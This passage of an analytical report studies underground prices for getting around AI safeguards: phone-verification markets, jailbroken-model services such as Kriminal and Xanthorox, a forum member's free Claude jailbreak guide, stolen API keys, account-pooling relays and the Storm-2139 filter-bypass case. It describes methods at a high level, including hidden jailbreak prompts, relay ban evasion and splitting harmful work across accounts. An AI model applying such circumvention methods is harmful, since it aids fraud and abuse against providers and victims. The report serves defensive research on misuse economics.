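Researchers at Cambridge have since turned this kind of price tracking into a permanent public service. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, described in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), collects daily prices for passing text-message verification on online platforms. Buyers pay for temporary use of a phone number to receive the code a platform sends to new users. According to the index's *Methodology*, the series began in July 2024 and covered 546 platforms and 198 countries and regions.

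A US phone number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X when the index launched its public dashboard (Reuters, *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers*, 2025). Jon Roozenbeek, one of the index's creators, suggested that numbers for WhatsApp and similar apps may cost more because these apps vet users more strictly, and he called X "quite lax". If he is right, the price gap reflects what else WhatsApp and X check, since both send a code to a phone.

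The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives the index's average prices over a year as $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the US and $0.10 in the UK. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo identification rules. Much of the protection a platform gets from a phone check therefore depends on the telephone rules of the country where the number originates.

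Sellers also spread the cost of one SIM card across hundreds of platforms. According to Anton Dek, who co-led the research, sellers recover the cost through popular services such as Facebook and Telegram, and whatever they earn from less popular platforms is profit. A low price for an obscure platform may therefore mean only that few people want accounts there.

Demand also changes prices over time. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the average price rose by 12 percent for Telegram and 15 percent for WhatsApp. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily target another. They suspect that influence campaigns caused the increases, in which case prices rose without any change in the defence.

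The index averages the prices of a few large vendors, weighted by how many verifications each has in stock. Because the weights reflect stock rather than sales, a large supply of cheap numbers that nobody wants could pull the average down. Quality also varies between vendors. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one big vendor and more than 90 percent with another. Many platforms have learned to block the cheap virtual numbers that some vendors use in place of physical SIM cards.

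The index will be most informative when something changes on a known date. In April 2025, the UK passed a law against SIM farms, which are large banks of SIM cards that can receive these codes. The researchers propose using the index to measure the law's effect. *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks* (Jackson, 2026) reports a recent police operation that offers another test. If UK prices rose afterwards while prices elsewhere did not, that would be good evidence that the operation had raised the cost of fake accounts.

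The index covers at least one AI company, OpenAI, which its methodology groups with cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services. The platform averages that Cambridge published with the *Science* paper do not include OpenAI. Even a current price would describe only a narrow defence. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* says that the company no longer requires a phone number to open an account or use ChatGPT, and asks for one only when a user creates their first API key, the credential that lets a program use OpenAI's models. The price of an OpenAI verification is therefore close to the price of passing one step towards programmatic access, and gives no information about the model's refusals or filters.

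### What made these prices usable

The four studies worked as well as they did because of features that an illicit market does not always have.

These black-market prices could measure a defence partly because the goods were standard. A CAPTCHA answer is right or wrong, and a text-message code either activates an account or doesn't. Twitter accounts varied more, and some were several months old with invented biographies, but buyers could still compare prices per thousand.

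Test purchases mattered more than anything else in the Twitter study, where the price stayed flat while most of the goods stopped working. Test purchases also require legal care. Motoyama and colleagues never used the solutions they bought, and the Twitter researchers did not buy accounts at other companies because they could not get permission.

High volume made repeated measurement affordable and gave sellers a reason to compete. A long price series was just as important, because with only a few weeks of data, the fall in Google account prices could have looked like noise, and nobody would have seen prices recover after Google acted.

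A price is also easier to interpret when only one defence affects it. The price of CAPTCHA solving comes closest to this. Several defences affect the price of a finished account, so the researchers had to compare otherwise similar goods, such as Twitter accounts with and without a confirmed email address, or prices before and after a single change.

These markets also had the advantage that sellers had to repeat most of the work of defeating the check for later customers. Each CAPTCHA needed new labour, and a phone number worked for only a handful of accounts at the same company. The exception was the free-number method, which cost almost nothing to repeat, and its price differed most from the cost of getting past the check.

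### How the AI goods compare

The table scores the four kinds of AI goods against these conditions. The scores are judgements about how each good works and do not depend on what sellers currently charge.

| Condition | Jailbreak prompt | Wrapper service | Uncensored model | Resold access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard good | No | No | Yes, for a given file | Mostly |
| Test purchases | Feasible, but need repeating | Feasible, but need repeating | Easy | Need permission from the provider |
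| High volume | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, but mostly free downloads | Probably |
| Long series | Hard, as patches change the product | Hard, as sellers reuse names | Possible | Possible |
| One defence per price | Mostly | No | No provider's defence involved | Partly |
| Seller repeats the work for new customers | No | Partly | No | Mostly |

A jailbreak prompt for a named model mainly defeats that model's safeguards, so jailbreak prompts do well on the condition most prices fail. But two prompts at the same price can differ in which requests they work on and how often they work, and the seller does no new work for later buyers. Regular test purchases would show how long prompts keep working, which may be more useful to know than their price.

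The case for inferring the cost of defeating safeguards from price is weakest for wrapper services, because the fee covers several things and the underlying model can change without the customer noticing. Test purchases could at least show whether a service works and perhaps which model it uses.

An uncensored model is easy to standardise and test because everyone who downloads a given file gets the same model. But it is usually free, and would stay free even if every commercial provider doubled the strength of its safeguards. A fee for running one mostly pays for computing and convenience.

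Resold access most resembles the earlier cases because sellers have to replace accounts as providers ban them. People clearly create such accounts in large numbers. *Anthropic Accuses DeepSeek of Stealing Models Through 24,000 Fake Accounts*, a newsletter article, reports Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude more than 16 million queries. They allegedly wanted the accounts to train their own models, so this is evidence of bulk registration, not retail sales.

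The category still mixes different goods. A seller who opens new accounts has to pass the provider's registration checks, while the price of a stolen account depends on how well its owner protected it and how much credit it has left. An analyst would need to track the two kinds of account separately.

A provider could repeat the Twitter study with new accounts. Anthropic, for example, could regularly buy fraudulent Claude accounts, some that had passed its identity check and some that had not faced it, and record how long each kind lasted. The difference in cost per working day would roughly measure how much the check adds to an attacker's costs. To learn how much its refusals and filters add, Anthropic would still have to pay people to attack them.

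## What jailbreaks and uncensored model services sell for

Price data for jailbreaks and uncensored model services come from one academic survey of the market in 2023 and from security firms that have since examined a few services at a time. There is no daily price index like Cambridge's for this market.

### The first price survey

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of malicious applications built on large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. It examined 13,353 listings collected from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Only 25 of the listings advertised such an application, and they covered 14 services.

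The researchers asked sellers for a free sample and paid where they had to. They obtained nine services this way, although some other sellers took their money and sent nothing. They read a service's source code or watched its network traffic to find out which model it used. They were still unsure about three services, so they trained a classifier on about 15,000 responses from six candidate models until it usually identified the model that produced a response.

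They then sent each service 31 malicious requests, three times each. The table shows how often a request for malware produced code that compiled, and how often a request for a phishing email produced one that passed a standard readability test.

| Service | Asking price | Found underneath | Code that compiled | Readable phishing emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | Davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 65% | 87% |
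| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | Uncensored version of Llama 2 | 21% | 87% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 57% | 93% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 52% | 100% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 67% | 50% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 5% | 0% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 22% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt | 29% | 27% |
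| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt | 11% | 0% |

The five services that the researchers did not obtain cost between $80 and $199 a month.

Lin and colleagues found no clear link between price and performance. EscapeGPT, XXXGPT and BadGPT are the best services to compare because all three used GPT-3.5 and their sellers faced much the same refusals. EscapeGPT was the cheapest of the three and worked best by a wide margin. BadGPT cost nearly twice as much, although the three prices should have been about the same if they measured the cost of getting past those refusals. Only 14 percent of XXXGPT's answers to malware requests contained any code.

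DarkGPT, Evil-GPT and WolfGPT used older OpenAI models that the researchers class as uncensored, so their customers were not paying anyone to get past refusals. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT were both sold as source code that called those models, but WolfGPT cost fifteen times as much. Its phishing emails were better than Evil-GPT's, and its malware was slightly worse.

Of the products on sale, CodeGPT and MakerGPT were the closest to a plain jailbreak prompt, and they cost a few tokens of a forum's own currency. People could also get similar prompts without going to a criminal seller. On two public sites where people share chatbots, the researchers found 198 that would produce malicious content, and 143 of them displayed their instructions openly. On average, 26 percent of the malware requests sent to one site's chatbots produced code that compiled, compared with 30 percent on the other site. Even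 the lower rate was higher than the rates for four of the nine services in the table. The comparison favors the public chatbots, however, because the researchers counted only those that had given at least one usable malicious answer.

None of these products was very good. When asked for programs to exploit two software flaws, the nine services produced 22 that compiled, none of which worked. The 83 participants in a survey recognised 78 percent of the phishing emails written by malicious AI applications, compared with 69 percent of other phishing emails.

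By March 2024, only four of the nine services were still available. DarkGPT, Evil-GPT and WolfGPT had stopped working because OpenAI retired the models they depended on, so their disappearance was not a sign of stronger safeguards.

### Asking prices since 2025

The next table brings the prices up to 2026. It covers services that security researchers chose to examine or mention, so the sample may not be typical of the market.

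| Service | Date | Asking price | Found underneath | Model safeguard defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT 4 and namesakes | October 2024 to June 2026 | By subscription; up to $5,000 for tools under this and similar names | Often Grok or Mixtral | Grok's refusals; Mixtral is open-weight |
| Xanthorox | From February 2025 | $300 a month; $2,500 a year for an advanced package | Gemini, at least in part | Gemini's refusals |
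| GhostGPT | July 2026 | $50 a week | Not established | Unknown |
| APEX AI | First half of 2026 | $100 a month | Not established | Unknown |
| MessiahGPT | First half of 2026 | 50 free queries, then from $8 a month | The seller claims an original model | None, if the claim is true |
| Kriminal | August 2026 | $12.99 to $99 a month, or 10 cents a message | Mainly Grok; also Claude, Mistral and Llama | Grok's refusals, and probably Claude's |
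| Luciferus | August to September 2026 | $35 to $75 a month on a forum; $22 to $47.14 on its own site | Probably Qwen, an open-weight model | No commercial provider's |

The price of each service could reflect the cost of finding a jailbreak, the cost of running the model, the convenience of a finished product, or the value of a brand name.

### Kriminal: a metered resale business

*How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, by the security company ThreatDown, shows that the chatbot Kriminal runs mainly on a jailbroken Grok, although its operators advertise it as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". ThreatDown read the code that Kriminal's website sends to visitors' browsers and found a list of suppliers, the main one being xAI, which makes Grok. When the researchers asked the chatbot for its instructions, it returned a single block of text that goes out with every request and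 tells the model to ignore its restrictions. The news site SiliconANGLE covered the findings in *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026).

The four paid plans include about 200, 600, 1,200 and 1,800 messages a month, which works out to 6.5, 5.8, 5.0 and 5.5 cents per message, so customers pay roughly in proportion to their usage. A jailbreak costs the same to find however many messages a customer sends, but the bill from xAI grows with each message. The pricing therefore looks like that of a business passing on the cost of running a model, plus a margin, although a seller might also charge heavy users more because they are willing to pay more.

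Kriminal charges 15 cents for a message to Claude and 10 cents for one to Grok. The difference could be due to Claude's stronger refusals, but it could also be that Claude costs Kriminal more to rent or that customers value its answers more. ThreatDown could not tell how Kriminal obtains its access to Claude.

Kriminal's homepage advertises more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. At 10 cents each, those messages would have brought in $1,840. Revenue would be higher if subscribers paid for messages they never sent, and the seller may have invented both numbers. If they are roughly right, sales that small could not have paid for much of a search for a new jailbreak.

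### Xanthorox: discovery, privacy and a restricted product

Xanthorox is the most likely of the seven to be charging for getting past a major provider's safeguards. Its developer claims to run original models on private servers. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested it for the security firm Trend Micro and wondered, in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, why an original model would need a jailbreak in its instructions. The chatbot repeatedly identified itself as Google's Gemini, and Google confirmed that Xanthorox had been using its models against its rules.

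Some of the $300 monthly fee may therefore pay for finding the jailbreak and replacing banned accounts. Customers are also paying for a promise of privacy that they cannot check. The advanced package adds customised models and round-the-clock support, but it costs $2,500 a year, or about $208 a month, which is less than the basic subscription. The lower price seems designed to get customers to commit for a year, and the cost of circumvention would not easily explain it.

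The chatbot wrote good malicious code, but it had no internet access and didn't know about fairly recent software flaws. Its developer also threatened to close the account of anyone who used it to make phishing sites. Sancho and colleagues suggest the developer left out internet access because Google might have noticed what customers were doing. If so, Google's monitoring made the product worse without stopping its sale, and someone looking only at the price would have missed the effect.

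Kriminal's cheapest plan costs less than a twentieth as much as Xanthorox. This gap is not evidence that Gemini's refusals are more expensive to defeat than Grok's, though they might be, because the products went on sale at different times, have different message limits and are meant for different customers.

### WormGPT: a name for sale

Rapid7 found that the WormGPT name has outlived the original product. Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* describes two unrelated chatbots that sellers advertised under that name in October 2024 and February 2025. Researchers at Cato Networks, a network security company, traced the first to Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the second to Grok. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* quotes the Cato researchers' view that the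 Grok version was a wrapper with instructions to bypass Grok's refusals.

SC Media reports that sellers have asked up to $5,000 for tools with names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. Rapid7 counts WormGPT 4 among the copycats, which often use Grok or Mixtral. Kriminal offered a jailbroken Grok for $12.99 in August 2026, so most of a four-figure price for a Grok wrapper would have to be for something other than the jailbroken model. Some expensive offers may include source code or permanent access, but a famous name probably explains part of the difference.

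Availability is more informative than price here. One wrapper around Grok was on sale in February 2025 and another in August 2026. Grok changed a good deal in those 18 months, so the two sellers may have used different methods, but xAI's safeguards had not stopped such sales by the later date.

### Luciferus and the unverified services

The seller of Luciferus offers it as an alternative to jailbreaking. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos examined the service and thinks, with low confidence, that it runs on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. No provider can patch a copy of Qwen on the seller's own computers, so customers are presumably paying for hosting and for a service that behaves consistently from week to week.

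Luciferus also has two price lists. Each of the three prices on its website is about 37 percent below the corresponding price on the forum. The tiers have different names and may differ in other ways, but if they are the same product, the difference in price comes from where an analyst looks rather than from the model. Sophos asked the cheapest version for simple malware and received source code, but did not run the code.

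The seller of MessiahGPT claims to have trained a model from scratch, with no concept of harm or illegality. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* notes that outsiders cannot verify the technical claims. The price makes training from scratch hard to believe. At $8 a month, a seller would need 125,000 monthly payments to recover even $1 million in training costs, before paying to run the model. A modified open-weight model is much more plausible at that price, and the fee would then again pay mostly for hosting.

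APEX AI's $100 is an introductory price, and the seller warns that it will rise. The seller in the Russian advertisement admits that the product is ordinary AI, with "no demons in the server room". Rapid7 says that GhostGPT's selling points are easy access and uncensored answers, and that its capabilities have had little independent testing. There is no reliable information about the model underneath any of these three services, so nothing about safeguards can be inferred from their prices.

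### A jailbreak given away

Some working jailbreaks are given away for free. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) follows a Russian-speaking forum member known as Trim. On 13 March 2026, Trim introduced himself with a detailed guide to getting past the refusals of one of Anthropic's Claude models. He claimed that his income depended on these methods, but wrote that he was sharing them for free because he was new and wanted to earn the forum's trust. Another member replied with technical details and confirmed that the methods worked.

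Trim returned on 21 June with an automated platform that scans websites for security flaws. It uses a newer Claude model for some of the most important work, along with fourteen conventional scanning tools and a second AI model that writes reports. He gave the first 50 testers free access and asked for partners to help him make money from the platform.

Trim charged nothing in March or June, although his methods had clearly taken skill and time to develop. What he gained was reputation. If he starts charging for the platform, the fee will cover the scanning tools and reports as well as the jailbreak. Maor presents the case as a rapid move from tutorial to commercial product, and the product did appear quickly, but free trials and a search for partners are not evidence that anyone has paid for it.

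Trim's free guide also recommended other models for when Claude refused. His last resort was to rent a powerful server for $3 an hour and run a large uncensored model on it.

### How free models limit prices

At $3 an hour, someone who needed a large uncensored model for 20 hours a month would spend $60 on the server. The bill would reach the price of Xanthorox only after 100 hours. Smaller models run on an ordinary computer at almost no extra cost.

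10a Labs counted about 89 new original uncensored models a month on Hugging Face in the 22 months before November 2025. Then a free tool automated the removal of refusals, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026), which counts only models whose publishers openly label them uncensored or similar, found 6,644 in July 2026. People and programs had downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days.

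Lin, Li and colleagues (*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 2025) started from a small set of known uncensored models and datasets, used the recorded links between models to find others, and identified 11,598. Roughly three quarters were compressed copies, which leaves about 2,950. That is fairly close to the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs found, though the two studies cover different periods and use different definitions. The list of 11,598 includes a popular Mistral model that its developer released without moderation, so nobody had to remove safeguards from it.

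Uncensored models still don't answer every harmful request. In the 2025 study's tests, models that developers had uncensored by retraining gave a harmful answer 78 percent of the time, up from 21 percent for the original models. For models altered by directly disabling the refusal mechanism, the figure rose from 13 to 68 percent.

Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums and found 32 relevant listings. Twenty promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a free local substitute for services such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. Anyone able to follow those instructions has little reason to pay for an expensive subscription.

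Many people do pay, because running a model takes equipment and some skill. The same researchers found 52 websites that ran on uncensored models, and about 70 percent of the sites charged. One erotic role-play site renamed two free models and sold subscriptions for $19.99 to $99.99 a month. Its more expensive plans added voice calls and access to stronger commercial models.

A simple inequality shows how a free model limits what a seller can charge for a jailbroken commercial one. Suppose a buyer would use the free model for H hours a month at a running cost of h dollars an hour. Setting it up is worth s dollars a month to avoid, and the commercial model's better answers are worth q dollars a month. The buyer will pay no more than

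p = hH + s + q

With h = $3, H = 20, s = $40 and q = $50, the limit is $150 a month. If open-weight models improve until the commercial model has no advantage, q falls to zero and the limit drops to $100. The jailbroken service would then have to cut its price or lose the customer, even if the commercial provider's safeguards were as strong as before or much stronger.

The size of q today depends on the job. Sancho and colleagues argue that criminals rely on jailbroken commercial models because models they can run themselves are not as good. For ordinary hacking, Risky Business' more recent *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that a locally run Qwen model could now do the work that an attacker of limited skill did, with some success, using Claude and GPT models. That claim is a judgement rather than a test result, but it fits the growth in free models. ThreatDown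 likewise thinks that a criminal choosing between GhostGPT at $50 a week and a free model "has an easy decision". The choice is harder for someone who wants the best available model for a difficult attack, or who does not know how to install a model.

Entry prices have fallen, as would be expected with free competition. In the 2023 survey, the cheapest monthly subscription was $64.98. In 2026, MessiahGPT, Kriminal and Luciferus all had plans below $25. The comparison is rough, since the cheap plans may limit usage and neither group of services is a representative sample. But AISI found in its tests that some safeguards had become much harder to defeat, whereas an analyst who used price to measure their strength would conclude that safeguards had become weaker.

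### A growing industry or repackaged public models

Security firms describe this market in two quite different ways. Trellix sees an industry moving from experiments to commerce, with price tiers, customer support, regular updates and sometimes reviews. When a seller advertised an early version of APEX AI, interested buyers replied within a day. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports a similar view from researchers, who say high costs and restricted access are becoming less of an obstacle to criminals.

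ThreatDown found that most "criminal AI" is a jailbroken mainstream model, a marked-up resale of another service, or a scam that takes payment and delivers nothing. Criminals who train their own models are extremely rare. Sophos adds that sellers use AI as a marketing label, often for unconfirmed capabilities, and that some forum members remain sceptical of the technology.

Rapid7 describes real demand and increasing commercialisation, but also products that are "little more than repackaged public models marketed at inflated prices". It says the cheap products serve inexperienced fraudsters, while professional systems can cost thousands of dollars because they connect well with other criminal tools.

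The two accounts are compatible, since a business can grow by repackaging what others have made. The evidence for repackaging is stronger, because researchers have examined several services and found familiar models, while the evidence for growth is mostly advertisements and product features, which show what sellers hope to sell. All of these firms sell security products or services and benefit when customers worry about criminals using AI, although ThreatDown's unflattering account of the products does little to add to that worry.

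Whether the prices are inflated depends on what it costs to provide the service. Venice, a company that openly sells access to AI models, charges $0.20 per million tokens of input to its uncensored model, according to 10a Labs. Tokens are the fragments of words in which AI companies measure text. A thousand-token message would cost 0.02 cents, plus a charge for the reply. Kriminal's 10 cents looks high by comparison, even allowing for a more capable model and the risks of selling to criminals.

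Wages might be a better guide than subscription prices to what it costs to find a jailbreak, because an employer who hires someone to look for jailbreaks is paying for the search directly. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more forum members looking to hire or work with AI specialists, including people skilled at writing prompts.

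## What stolen and resold model access sells for

Customers of Kriminal and Xanthorox pay for answers that model providers have tried to block. Most people who buy resold access get the ordinary model, with its refusals intact, for far less than the provider charges. The trade in resold access appears to be much larger than the trade in jailbreaks. Its sellers focus on obtaining accounts, which they open in bulk, steal or share, and replace when a provider closes them.

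### How access reaches the buyer

Some of the model access on sale is stolen. Companies usually pay for AI models by usage, so anyone who copies an API key can use the models at its owner's expense. Security researchers call the use or resale of a victim's access LLMjacking. Morin's *LLMjacking* (2026) traces the practice from the first reports in May 2024 to a commercial market by early 2026.

Thieves find API keys in public code or take them from infected computers. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a batch of data, stolen from 5,871 infected machines, that appeared on Telegram in August 2026. Kirk's team at Okta, which makes login systems, found dozens of valid API keys in it, along with thousands of valid session tokens, which keep a user logged in to a service. Other thieves look for AI servers left open to the internet. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen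 and Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign in which bots searched for such servers and a marketplace's own machines tested the ones they found within two to eight hours. The marketplace then sold access to models from more than 30 providers.

Free offers are a second source of supply. A service called Poison Claude collects the $100 bonus credits that Amazon's cloud business gives to new accounts and uses them to run Anthropic's models for its customers. Startup credits are worth more, up to $350,000 from Google and $100,000 from Anthropic. Bots do much of the signing up. Over one month, Okta recorded more than 105,000 attempts from only 251 internet addresses to register for an AI video company's free trial.

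Sellers also split genuine subscriptions among several customers, which is possible because a flat monthly fee buys far more usage than the same money spent through an API key. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* lists this among the most common tactics, together with reselling unused quotas and misusing discounts for companies and universities. Some sellers pay for accounts with stolen credit cards, but Qian could not establish how many.

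Operators then pool the accounts behind a relay, known in China as a transfer station. A relay is a server that sends each customer's request to the provider through one of the pooled accounts and passes back the answer, so the provider sees the relay's address instead of the customer's. *The Rise of LLMJacking*, a November 2026 report from Google Threat Intelligence Group, covers relays that run on stolen access. Google calls them "LLM Mixers", and one set of criminals usually steals the access while another runs the relay (David 2026, *LLMjacking*). The software is often legitimate, and Willison (2026) notes that most relays use free programs designed to spread requests across several keys.

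Customers pay in yuan or cryptocurrency and receive a key that works only with the relay. Some buy wholesale and resell to individuals. Few people run more than one or two stages of the chain, according to Qian, so a provider that shuts down a relay leaves the account suppliers and customers in place. The retail market is developed enough to have price-comparison sites and affiliate programmes, which Matt Lenhard found in an investigation that skybrian's *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud* quotes at length. The ten busiest relays he tracked had 3.6 million visits a month in total.

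### The discounts

Sellers of resold access usually advertise a discount from the official price. The largest discount in a news report comes from a September 2026 Financial Times interview with John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group. Long Yue's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”* (2026), a Chinese article about the interview, reports that dark-web markets were selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at up to 97 percent off. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6.

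The table lists this figure alongside others from 2026, including Poison Claude's rates, as reported in ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*, and a Chinese customer's account of the market in *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*.

| Offer | Date | Asking price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace in Operation Bizarre Bazaar | January 2026 | 40–60% off | Cohen and Fogel |
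| Claude through Chinese relays | May 2026 | 70–90% off | Qian |
| Relays on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site | Mid-2026 | 80–90% off | *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* |
| $3,333 of Anthropic credit | July 2026 | 425 yuan, about 98% off | Lenhard, quoted by skybrian |
| Poison Claude | Mid-2026 | 85–95% off | ITPro |
| Resale services that Okta studied | September 2026 | Sometimes 70–90% off | Kirk |
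| Dark-web markets | September 2026 | Up to 97% off | Long |
| Jet Night, unlimited plan | November 2026 | About $60 a month | David |

In Lenhard's example, 425 yuan buys $3,333 of credit, or about 0.13 yuan per dollar of credit. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is less than two cents. The article's conversion, "$0.13 of usage per $1 spent", cannot be right, because at that rate the buyer would be paying more than the official price.

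The table shows that discounts of 80 percent or more were common by the middle of the year. It is not evidence that access became cheaper during the year, because the January discount of about half comes from one marketplace, while the September discount of 97 percent is the largest that Google found across many sellers.

A discount also depends on which official price the seller compares against. The Chinese customer estimates that a fully used $200 Claude subscription provides about $4,000 of usage at Anthropic's API rates. A relay that buys the subscription and sells all of that usage at 90 percent off takes in $400, twice what it paid. The relay breaks Anthropic's rules by sharing the account, but it doesn't need a stolen key or a false identity. In this case, most of the apparent discount comes from the lower price Anthropic gives subscribers.

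Flat-rate plans make prices even harder to compare. Jet Night, which Google believes runs on stolen keys, saves a customer 40 percent on $100 worth of usage a month and 97 percent on $2,000 worth. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes Poison Claude plans that limit the number of requests but not their length, so customers who send longer requests pay less per token. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that many transfer stations sell their own credits, and the seller decides how much usage each credit buys.

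A relay's discount per token can also overstate how much its customers save. Providers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed on the same account. Qian explains that relays often lose this lower rate when they switch accounts, so their customers pay the rate for new text when the same text is processed again. If a relay sells tokens at 80 percent off but charges for twice as many tokens at the rate for new text, the customer saves 60 percent.

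### What the price pays for

Sellers of stolen and resold access rarely pay the normal cost of running the model. The victim pays when a key is stolen, and the provider or a cloud company pays when a relay uses free credits. Most of a seller's spending therefore goes on getting accounts, keeping them open and running the relay. In a competitive market, the price should be close to that spending plus a margin, so it is a rough measure of the cost of beating account controls.

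The resale price, rather than its discount from the official price, shows the most a buyer has to pay to get past a provider's controls. Suppose a provider charges $100 for some usage and a relay charges $10. Someone in a blocked region can get the usage for $10, so getting past the block and the identity checks costs that person at most $10 in cash. Subtracting the official price would put that cost at minus $90, which makes no sense as a measure of the controls' strength. If the provider doubled its official price to $200 and the relay still charged $10, the discount would grow from 90 to 95 percent without any change in the controls.

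A relay can charge less than its accounts cost if it has another source of income. Every request and answer passes through the relay's server, and records of skilled programming work are useful for training other models. Several Chinese developers have said that cheap access merely attracts customers and that the profit comes from selling these records. Qian could not verify how widespread this is. If a relay earned $5 a month from each customer's records, it could charge each customer $10 a month, spend $12 on accounts, and still make money. Some relays also cut costs by secretly substituting a cheaper model.

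Victims' losses are no guide to what the seller spent. Google reports that stolen access has produced charges of more than $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* describes a testing organisation that lost $600,000 in AI credits through one stolen key. Resold at 90 percent off, $100,000 of stolen usage would bring in at most $10,000, and the key may have cost the thief almost nothing to find. Some providers now log out the affected users and remove their payment cards, which limits the loss and shortens the time a seller can use the account.

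Relays get access from several sources, so blocking one may hardly change the price. The anonymous article *Half the ‘AI APIs’ You’re Buying Are Lying to You* (gogoduck912, 2026) reports that Anthropic began checking in January 2026 whether requests made through its subscriptions came from its own software. Two large relays then lost 60 to 80 percent of their monthly revenue. The article concluded in May that reselling subscriptions was effectively over. However, the Chinese customer still described it as a source of cheap access later in the year, and Kirk found nearly 900 people actively using Poison Claude, which relied on free cloud credits.

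Suppose a dollar of usage costs a relay 5 cents through shared subscriptions and 8 cents through free credits. If Anthropic stopped all sharing, the relay would switch to free credits and its cost would rise by 3 cents, no matter how difficult sharing had become. The price follows the cheapest route still available, so we can infer little from it about how strong the controls on the other routes are.

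### The model still refuses

A relay passes on the provider's refusals along with its other answers, so a buyer who wants harmful help still needs a jailbreak. The relay's price reflects the account controls but not the model safeguards.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers obtaining access on an industrial scale through pooled accounts, automatic registration and abused free trials, but reports that in early 2026 they had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities" against the core security logic of leading models. Google makes one of those models and has an interest in saying so, and AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Even so, a fall in the price of accounts would not be evidence that jailbreaks had become easier to find.

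Resold access can weaken model safeguards, though, partly because some of it does not come from a commercial provider. The open servers that Operation Bizarre Bazaar targeted included some on which organisations ran models themselves. These servers may have no filters, and the models on them may be uncensored.

For an attacker looking for a jailbreak, the more important effect of a relay is that it protects them from losing their own accounts. Failed attempts normally get the attacker's accounts banned, as in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. With a relay, the provider bans one of the relay's accounts, and the attacker's next request goes out through another. Qian reports that suppliers can replace a banned relay within hours. She also points out that someone could spread a harmful project over many accounts so that each request looks innocent. Cheap access thus reduces the cost of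 attacking the safeguards, even though it leaves them in place.

### Storm-2139

One group sold stolen access together with a way past the filters. In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to generate illicit content with its Azure OpenAI service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that the keys came from public websites and that Microsoft sued ten people that December. Microsoft announced in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that it was naming the main developers of the tools that got past the safeguards.

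Microsoft says a network of hackers it calls Storm-2139 used stolen logins to enter AI services and changed what the services could do. The network then sold access to other malicious groups, with instructions for making harmful content (Bass, 2025, *Microsoft Outs Hackers Behind Tools to Bypass Generative AI Guardrails*). The resulting content included nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft identified people in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

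This case is an exception to the rule that resold access leaves model safeguards alone, but it supports the reason for the rule, because a stolen key alone was not enough to produce the images. Malpedia's *Storm-2139*, an entry in a reference database run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, says that the group used custom software to get past Microsoft's filters and mentions allegations that members modified customers' systems. A stolen business account may therefore give an intruder more control over the filters than an ordinary subscriber has, which would make such accounts worth more to people who want harmful content.

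The price of such a package covers both kinds of safeguard, so an analyst would have to compare it with the price of plain access to the same model to separate the two. If plain stolen access cost $10 a month and access with the filters disabled cost $40, the $30 difference would pay for the software, the instructions, the seller's additional legal risk and any extra profit. As with Twitter accounts that had a confirmed email address, the difference between the two prices would be more informative than either price alone.

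### Who buys resold access

Most demand seems to have nothing to do with harmful requests. Unit 42 says that many customers of transfer stations are developers looking for cheap access. Lenhard found that buyers mainly want cheap tokens, a way around regional restrictions, or a model's answers to train another model. OffSeq's *How fake signups drive AI fraud*, a summary of Okta's research, adds anonymity as a motive, which could appeal to criminals but also to people who want privacy.

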